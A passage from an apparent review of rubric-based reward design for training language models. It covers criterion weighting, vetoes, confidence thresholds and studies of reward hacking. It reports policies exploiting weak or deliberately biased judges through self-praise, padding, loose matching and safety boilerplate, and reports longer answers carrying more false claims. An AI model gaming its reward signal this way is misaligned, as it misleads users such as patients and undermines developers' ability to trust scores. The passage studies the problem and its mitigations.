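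Deleting criteria with no spread makes sense for a single GRPO step, because a criterion that gives every answer the same result doesn't change any advantage. But the method deletes criteria that every answer fails as well as those that every answer meets. If all the answers give the same wrong date, for example, it deletes the criterion about the date.

### Rubrics that prefer expert writing

Developers can also check whether a rubric agrees with experts by using it to score expert work. Meta did this in September 2026 with sections of published computer science papers, as the news site Novaknown reported in *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length.

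The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Having GPT-5.6 first write a rubric for each task made the judge's bias worse, and the replacement won every time. The criteria tended to penalize the human authors for things they had left out on purpose, and to reward breadth and fluent prose.

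To fix this, Meta rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics until the resulting rubrics scored the experts' sections higher. Over seven rounds, on papers that hadn't influenced the revisions, the experts went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with the new rubrics. It scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three rubrics, on a scale where the human sections score 10.

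Those rubrics are part of Meta's method, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may favor the trained model. The blind tests are more independent but small. Researchers comparing sections for their own papers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 cases, and readers of short stories preferred it in 19 of 20. For Wikipedia articles, the same approach raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 10.

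Novaknown mentions no measurement of factual accuracy. A rubric that reliably gives expert writing higher scores could be rewarding its restraint and style rather than its accuracy.

### Mistakes nobody listed, and mistakes in the list

Mahmoud and colleagues pointed out that required facts are easier to list than errors. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model struggles to write useful pitfall criteria because it must predict a policy's most common or serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

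The wording of the pitfalls may also have been a problem. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault, failing to warn about overcorrection. A pitfall in the companion science dataset describes good behavior: the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a certain constant determines how well boric acid dissolves. Both have a weight of −1, so the second, read literally, takes a point from answers that avoid this mistake.

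That science rubric also shows how little a reference answer may contribute. The reference is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most must come from the question or the model's own knowledge. The question asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one criterion gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. An answer that invents an explanation could earn those points, which an answer saying there is no such term would probably lose.

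Comparing answers can also introduce false claims into a rubric. In their limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues imagine an answer that adds "This reaction is specific to CO2" and present this as a desirable quality that the original rubric overlooked. The statement is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a criterion that rewarded it would train the policy to repeat the error. Under the OnlineRubrics instructions, the model must base each new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge, which makes such mistakes harder to avoid.

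*QUBRIC* has a similar weakness. Its instructions treat anything that appears in both the stronger model's answer and the policy's answer as probably essential, and make it a critical criterion. This works when the shared content is correct, but if both answers contain the same misconception, that misconception becomes a critical criterion too.

Searching for evidence first can help the criteria's author catch errors of this kind. It can also find well-known misconceptions for the criteria to forbid, like the one about the computing resources attention uses. It is less likely to help with a new error in a policy's answer, since no source will have discussed it.

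## Weights, penalties and vetoes

After choosing the criteria, a developer must decide how to combine the judge's verdicts into one reward. *Focal Reward* (2026) observes that earlier researchers mostly improved how criteria are written and judged, and paid less attention to this step.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weights, which set how much each criterion contributes, from the aggregation rule, which sets how the contributions combine. For example, a developer could make a correct dose worth 5 points or 10, and could separately decide whether points for other criteria can make up for a wrong dose.

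### Weights by category

A simple approach is to sort criteria into categories and give each category a fixed weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. An answer earns the pitfall weight by avoiding the mistake.

With the dataset's own points, the bicarbonate answer scored 16/23, or 0.70. With the category weights, it earns 2.0 for the two essential criteria and 1.4 for two of the three important ones. It gets nothing for the third important criterion, the optional one or the pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3, so the reward is 3.4/5.3, or about 0.64.

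The drop comes entirely from the missing warning about overcorrection. Adding that one sentence would raise the reward by 0.04 under the first scheme (1 point out of 23) and by 0.17 under the second (0.9 out of 5.3).

The denominator also varies between methods. *RAR^2* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) leave negative weights out of it, which would give the bicarbonate answer 15/22, or 0.68. The result can then be negative, so the second paper raises negative rewards to zero. Further faults therefore don't lower the reward of an answer already at zero.

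Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with the holistic method described earlier, in which the judge reads the rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer a single rating. They found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret and control, but brittle and hard to tune. A holistic judge could also deduct marks for an error that no criterion covers, such as the false sentence about potassium, although nobody can tell from the rating whether it did.

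### What happened without the weights

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the rubric removed.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 37.2% |
| Without category labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The policy trained without category labels did best, but its 1.6-point lead is probably not meaningful, since two runs with apparently the same setup differed by 1.3 points. Any effect of the weights seems to have been too small to detect.

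One likely reason is that these runs appear to have used the holistic rating. A judge can usually infer from the text that a safe dose matters more than an interpretation of the base deficit, so the labels add little information.

Even in a weighted sum, changing the weights often leaves the answers in the same order. The table below gives the GRPO advantages of the four example answers from the first section under three sets of weights.

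| Answer | Dataset's points | Category weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0 | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Original with the false potassium sentence | 0 | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Original with the explanation and warning | +1.41 | +1.67 | +1.61 |
| Formula, dose and warning only | −1.41 | −0.98 | −1.15 |

The updates change slightly in size, but the best and worst answers stay the same. No choice of weights separates the first two answers, because no criterion mentions potassium.

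GRPO's rescaling can also cancel a weight completely, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four answers differ only in that three include the warning and one doesn't. The three each have an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth has −1.73, whether the warning is worth 0.9 or 9.

HealthBench may also favor equal weights. Optional criteria make up 22% of RaR-Medicine's criteria but would have only about 9% of the total weight under the category scheme. HealthBench rewards many details of the kind they cover, which may be why training on essential criteria alone did worst. Like the earlier HealthBench results, these mostly reflect coverage, not the number of false claims.

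### Weights calculated from the answers

Other methods calculate weights from the scores of the policy's answers, partly because criteria can overlap. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that shows the calculation nearly always states the formula too, so largely the same content can earn 8 of the 23 points.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) corrects for this with "whitened uniform" weights. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores, which records how they vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, the weights are

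$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Suppose every criterion has a variance of 1, and two of them have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0 with the rest. Each of the two then gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{1.9}$, or about 0.73, while an independent criterion gets 1. The pair counts for 1.45 instead of 2, so the method reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. The paper reports that these weights made judges more accurate and the rubrics more useful for training.

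*MatrixReward* (2026) compares sources of weights more directly. It records how often each answer beats the others on each criterion, then calculates weights from the variation within criteria and the correlations between them. Policies trained with these weights averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks of general requests and writing, compared with 60.24 for policies trained with importance weights from the model that wrote the rubric. So the source of the weights can affect performance, though these benchmarks don't specifically test factual accuracy.

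Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. They treat each verdict as evidence about a single underlying quality $\theta$. In the standard two-parameter model, the chance that an answer meets criterion $k$ is

$$P(g_k = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_k(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Here $b_k$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_k$ is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A criterion with a high $a_k$ has more influence on the estimate of quality. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO with ordinary points.

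The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. That may not hold for a criterion against false statements. A thorough answer meets more of the other criteria, but it also makes more claims, any of which could be wrong. The criterion could then look uninformative and get little weight, even though the errors matter to the reader.

Fan and Yoon instead base each criterion's initial weight on its importance, using four classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication, which has the highest weight. During training, they shift weight toward groups of criteria that the policy often fails. They pool similar criteria from different prompts because errors on any single criterion are too rare to measure reliably. The penalty for a kind of error could rise if the policy began to make it more often, but only if the judge noticed the errors.

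### Criteria that other points can't outweigh

In any weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as an opportunity for reward hacking.

The bicarbonate rubric shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose a second answer recommends 600 mEq in the first four hours, four times the reference dose, but meets every other criterion. The table compares it with the original answer, which gives the reference dose but lacks the explanation, the interpretation and the warning.

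| Rule | Reference dose, three omissions | Four times the dose, otherwise complete |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's points | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Category weights | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Category weights, but zero if an essential criterion fails | 0.64 | 0 |
| Points for desired criteria, but zero if a pitfall criterion fails | 0 | 0.77 |

Both weighted sums favor the answer with the wrong dose. The third rule corrects this with a veto, which removes most or all of the reward when a critical criterion fails. The fourth rule also has a veto, but it produces the worst result in the table because its veto applies to the pitfall, which in this rubric is the missing warning. A veto therefore helps only if it applies to the right criteria.

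In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a veto like the one in the third row to train models that answer questions about images. They call the method hierarchical aggregation. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Additional criteria count only after the answer passes this test. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

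Before applying the veto, they stretch the scores within each group. For instance, a transcription with one mistake might score 0.99, and one with ten mistakes might still score 0.91. If these are the best and worst scores in a group where every answer passed, they become 1 and 0.5. Under the same formula, an answer slightly behind the best on two essential criteria can lose its whole reward, which seems harsh.

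The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions and compared their method with rewarding only the final answer. Their method had a higher average over 15 benchmarks each time (77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4). But it also changes how the judge works, and no comparison isolates the effect of the hierarchical aggregation. For both methods, they reported the saved version of the model that did best on those same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high.

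Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, put the veto on pitfall criteria instead, as in the fourth row. They also train a model on questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria for 50,248 questions, including pitfalls that describe common hallucinations and reasoning traps. Half of the reward depends on the final answer and half on the desired criteria. If the judge confirms that the answer fell into a pitfall, the answer gets no reward. The judge receives the answer and the criterion but not the image, so this veto can't catch a visual error that the rubric doesn't describe.

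On four measures of general and academic knowledge, the model averaged 66.25 with a reward for the final answer alone and 67.74 with the rubric added. The average rose to 68.04 when the researchers also scored each criterion separately and gave its credit only to the text up to the sentence that the judge cited. GRPO tends to reinforce a false sentence along with the good text around it. The change partly addresses this, because a criterion no longer gives credit to false sentences after the cited one, though it still does to earlier ones.

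On one visual mathematics benchmark, however, the score fell from 52.16 with the answer-only reward to 49.37 with the full method. Tian and colleagues didn't test the method without the veto, and the two main training runs used different batch sizes. The benchmarks score final answers, so they don't measure whether the explanations contain fewer unsupported claims.

Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, a good answer with three essential criteria has about a 14% chance of losing its entire reward. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that got 95.0% of individual criteria right but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. When the answers were deliberately deceptive, it gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of criteria, and a veto doesn't help if the judge misses the failure.

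If every answer in a group triggers the veto, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some answers were much closer to acceptable than others. Softer rules preserve more of these differences. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, breaking a non-negotiable criterion gives the answer a penalty score on that criterion's dimension but doesn't change its scores on the other dimensions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also considers groups of criteria that earn credit only if the answer meets all of them.

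*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score according to the other criteria it depends on. For example, credit for explaining why the first correction is partial could depend on whether the recommended dose is partial. The 600 mEq answer would then lose some credit for its explanation as well as for its dose.

### When one more claim pays

Weights and penalties also affect how much a policy writes. Suppose it could add one more claim to an answer. Let $p$ be the chance that the claim meets a new criterion, $w$ the weight of that criterion, $e$ the chance that the claim is false and the judge notices, and $c$ the penalty for a false claim. The expected change in the reward is

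$$\Delta = p\,w - e\,c$$

Including a claim raises the expected score if $pw > ec$, where $p$ is the chance that the claim meets a criterion worth $w$ points and $e$ is the chance that it is false and incurs a penalty of $c$ points. Suppose the criterion and the penalty are both worth 5 points, which is roughly the balance in RubricHub's medical rubrics. A claim with a 20% chance of meeting the criterion and a 30% chance of being false would then lower the expected score by 0.5 points.

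With a perfect judge, adding the claim gains 1 point and loses 1.5 on average, so it lowers the expected reward. If the judge detects only half of all false claims, the expected loss falls to 0.75 and adding the claim raises the expected reward, even though the claim is more likely to be false than useful. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single verdict, it detected only 6% of unsupported answers. At that rate, the expected loss would be 0.09 points. If the rubric has no criterion against false claims, the penalty is zero and any claim with a chance of meeting a criterion raises the expected reward.

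A single criterion such as "contains no false statements" has the further weakness, noted earlier, that it penalizes only the first error the judge notices. If the judge notices each false statement with probability $d$, the expected cost of the $n$th is

$$c\,d\,(1-d)^{n-1}$$

If the penalty is 5 points and $d$ is one half, the first false statement lowers the score by 2.5 points on average, the second by another 1.25 and the third by about another 0.63. Each extra guess can still earn credit, so guessing becomes more attractive as errors accumulate.

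Subtracting points for every false claim would keep the penalty per claim constant. A reward based on precision is only a partial solution, because an unsupported claim lowers precision less when the answer contains more claims. Adding one unsupported claim lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.73 if 8 of 10 claims were supported, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 if 32 of 40 were.

An all-or-nothing rule, which rewards an answer only if every claim is supported, has the opposite effect. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) and one with 30 claims about 21% of the time. A policy trained only on this rule would do best by claiming as little as possible.

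Multiplying the result by coverage restores a reason to write more. Suppose each claim has probability $s$ of being supported and meets one new criterion, and that all criteria have equal weight. The expected reward for $n$ claims is then proportional to $n s^n$, so adding another claim pays as long as

$$n < \frac{s}{1-s}$$

A model whose claims are 95% reliable should therefore stop at about 19 claims, and one whose claims are 80% reliable should stop at about 4. It makes sense for a less reliable model to write less, but the limit doesn't depend on what the reader needs. A patient may need ten pieces of information when the model's limit is four.

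Assuming independence probably exaggerates the effect of length. Several false claims in an answer can come from one mistaken premise. If errors cluster like this, long answers will pass more often than calculated here.

### Stated confidence thresholds

The right size for a penalty depends on how much certainty the user needs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating that level of certainty in the question and setting the penalty to match.

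They start from the problem described earlier, that a test rewards guessing if anything but a correct answer earns 0. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model uses a rubric to grade answers from 1 to 10. Even there, they suggest, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

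Under their proposal, the instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper has 2. The KnowRL reward described earlier is equivalent to a penalty of 2, which implies a threshold of two thirds.

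If a test states the threshold, one model can adapt and do well at every threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers would have to agree on the right penalty. Some examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have told candidates about penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want thresholds in mainstream benchmarks because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

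This is harder to apply to open-ended answers. Kalai and colleagues mostly consider single factual questions, and they acknowledge that their framework would count a biography with one falsehood and a biography with ten equally as errors. A developer could apply the penalty to each claim, but the policy could then raise its score by adding trivial true claims unless the rubric credited only relevant ones. Their three outcomes also don't distinguish serious errors from minor ones or cover other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question.

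It was also unclear whether one model could learn to follow different thresholds. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model with these penalties, but its rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure largely to GRPO. Most groups of answers contained only one or two different rewards. When there are two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as it canceled the weight of the warning in the earlier example. The model therefore received almost the same training signal whether the penalty for a mistake was 1 point or 9.

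The RLEC method subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so the method gradually scales down the rewards for high thresholds. The scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it multiplies the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one by the same factor.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the strictest target of 90%. When it had to answer every question, it was almost as accurate as a model trained with the ordinary reward (57.4% against 58.2%).

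In competition mathematics, the model mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. It did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, where its accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the ordinary model. A 30-billion-parameter version fell short by 37. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which makes the threshold less able to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. A rubric's penalty for false claims would probably have the same limitation, since it can discourage a guess only if the model has some indication that it is guessing.

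## How training for coverage can add false claims

The arithmetic in the previous section predicts that a policy will add doubtful claims if the rubric rewards content and the judge rarely penalizes errors. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran the most detailed test of this prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, where presence-based criteria carry about nine tenths of the weight in the medical rubrics.

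In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, then graded the answers. This let the researchers separate two problems: a judge can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and an answer can meet the criteria and still be worse.

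### Credit that stronger judges reject

Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit on 300 test prompts. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three stronger judges reject it. The share of new credit that is undeserved is then

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

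| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The true share could be higher, because credit counts as undeserved only if all three stronger judges reject it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

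The weak judge looks much better on ordinary answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts on answers from older GPT-4 models, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the three stronger judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9. A developer who tested judges only on answers like these could easily underestimate how many of a judge's mistakes a policy would learn to exploit.

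The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the explanations into three types. The table illustrates the types with invented answers for one criterion from the medical rubrics, which requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

| Type of error | Share | An answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
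| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy and often harmless." |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | "The blood changes in several ways during pregnancy." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

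The invented answers are incomplete or vague, not false, so undeserved credit doesn't measure how often answers contain hallucinations. But loose matching can reward false claims. In about a fifth of all cases, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. Such a judge might credit an answer that says red cell mass rises more than plasma volume, when the reverse is true. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how often the credited text was false.

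The undeserved credit coincided with worse results on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. The weak judge's own reward kept rising throughout, so one could not tell from it that training should stop.

A developer without access to stronger judges could look for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program measures how much less likely the same answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

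In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence in newer models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They again trained with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Late in the science run, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. The replication isn't fully independent, because the two papers share an author and both teams did most of their work at Scale AI.

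Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion isn't always rewarded. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the largest policy's average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

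### Judges with a planted bias

An ordinary judge has many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a single known bias. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second looks for an irrelevant feature. The reward is

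$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

The experiments covered four features on two datasets, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus for the feature, perhaps because the feature was too rare in answers to those prompts.

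An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
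| Instruction following | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it. The same relationship held for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but six runs with one small model are limited evidence.

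Of the four features, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Since the two training runs were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that a judge's bias can lower quality. Self-praise is also the feature closest to hallucination, because it can be false, as in the AdvancedIF experiments.

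CHERRL didn't include a bias toward long or detailed answers. If the pattern in the table holds for such a bias, a policy should exploit it very early, because longer answers often meet more criteria.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

A more accurate judge solves only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions, also without the rubric.

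| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Factual correctness scores fell with all three judges, by between 0.55 points (Claude) and 1.11 points (Gemini). The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

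The policy mostly learned to add content. The share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% before training to 42.5% afterward, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety messages, such as advice to see a doctor. These criteria are among the easiest to meet because nearly the same sentence fits almost any medical answer.

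Using a stronger judge still reduced the decline in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Judge errors therefore seem to account for a large part of the decline, and the rubrics may account for much of the rest.

An example from Ryu and colleagues, who trained the same model in a similar way, shows how extra content can introduce an error. The policy had to calculate the work done by a force field on a particle travelling once around a circle. It calculated the answer, 2π, without error, but then added a verification step containing the false claim that the field was conservative. This claim contradicts the answer, because a conservative field does no net work around a closed path, yet the policy ended by repeating 2π.

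On HealthBench conversations, which were not in the training data, the medical policy changed in the same direction but by less. Completeness rose by 0.84 and factual correctness fell by 0.42. A likely reason for the smaller changes is that the conversations differ from the training prompts, and answers to them grew only 1.7 times longer. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the result fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't have affected these ratings, because the policy didn't train on them and the judges didn't see them.

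### More false claims, but not a higher error rate

The lower rating for factual correctness could reflect a higher error rate or just longer answers. To find out, the researchers counted all claims and incorrect claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points during training. They compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would otherwise hide the effect of training.

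| Correlation with | Number of claims | Number of false claims | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting presence-based criteria | 0.439 | 0.204 | −0.008 |
| Meeting absence-based criteria | 0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |

When answers met more presence-based criteria, they contained more claims and more false claims, but the average claim was no more likely to be false. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, with weaker correlations (0.166, 0.071 and −0.013).

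Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 2 of them false. If it becomes 2.8 times as long, with the same density of claims and the same error rate, it will make about 56 claims, of which 5 or 6 are false. The factual correctness rating is based on the number of errors, so it would fall from 5 to 1. The average fall of 0.85 could therefore have occurred even if the policy is exactly as reliable per claim as before.

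So the evidence that coverage training adds false claims is stronger than the evidence that it makes a model less reliable. The added errors still matter to a patient who follows all the advice in an answer, because that patient is exposed to every false claim in it. Someone looking up a single fact cares more about the error rate.

Even the link with the number of false claims is weak, since a correlation of 0.204 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The evidence is also only correlational, because many things change during training and the researchers didn't vary the share of presence-based criteria to test its effect. They ran each configuration with only one random seed, so they can't say how much the results would differ between training runs.

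The instructions for the judges without a rubric probably contributed to the preference for the untrained model. Those judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes what the policy had learned to do. When judges graded individual criteria, however, answers met general criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" slightly more often after training (39.1%) than before (36.2%).

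The choice of judge can matter even more than these instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared untrained and rubric-trained models using two judges that didn't see the rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs on which it had a clear preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. The gap was much wider in science, where the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%.

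Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on human-written health rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 to 425 tokens, and training on the paper's own rubrics shortened it to 364. A short answer can still exploit a rubric in other ways, according to the paper.

Some evaluators now correct for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), about a medical model, uses a formula that came with HealthBench Professional. If $s$ is the ordinary score and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

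$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

On HealthBench's hardest conversations, $c$ is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.84 points on a 100-point scale. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters and score 25.3 after the adjustment, while GPT-5.6-sol's average about 1,700 characters and score 41.2. Undoing the adjustment using these average lengths would put KMed-31B slightly ahead, at about 41.7 to 38.9. The adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but it penalizes a useful true sentence as much as a false one of the same length.

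### Blaming the sum instead of the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to the weighted sum of criterion scores, in which easy criteria can outweigh a critical one. The paper tests this by training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with different rewards, using three seeds for each.

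The researchers scored the policies on HealthBench for coverage, using the criteria written for each conversation. They also scored them for "appropriateness", using separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
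| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a veto | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights or the length limit recovered almost none. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained with the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral. The policy trained with rewritten groups replied with about 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

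In another experiment, the researchers measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recalculating the reward. Naming one more item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3, which is within the judge's normal variation. This is stronger evidence about the incentive than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the answer.

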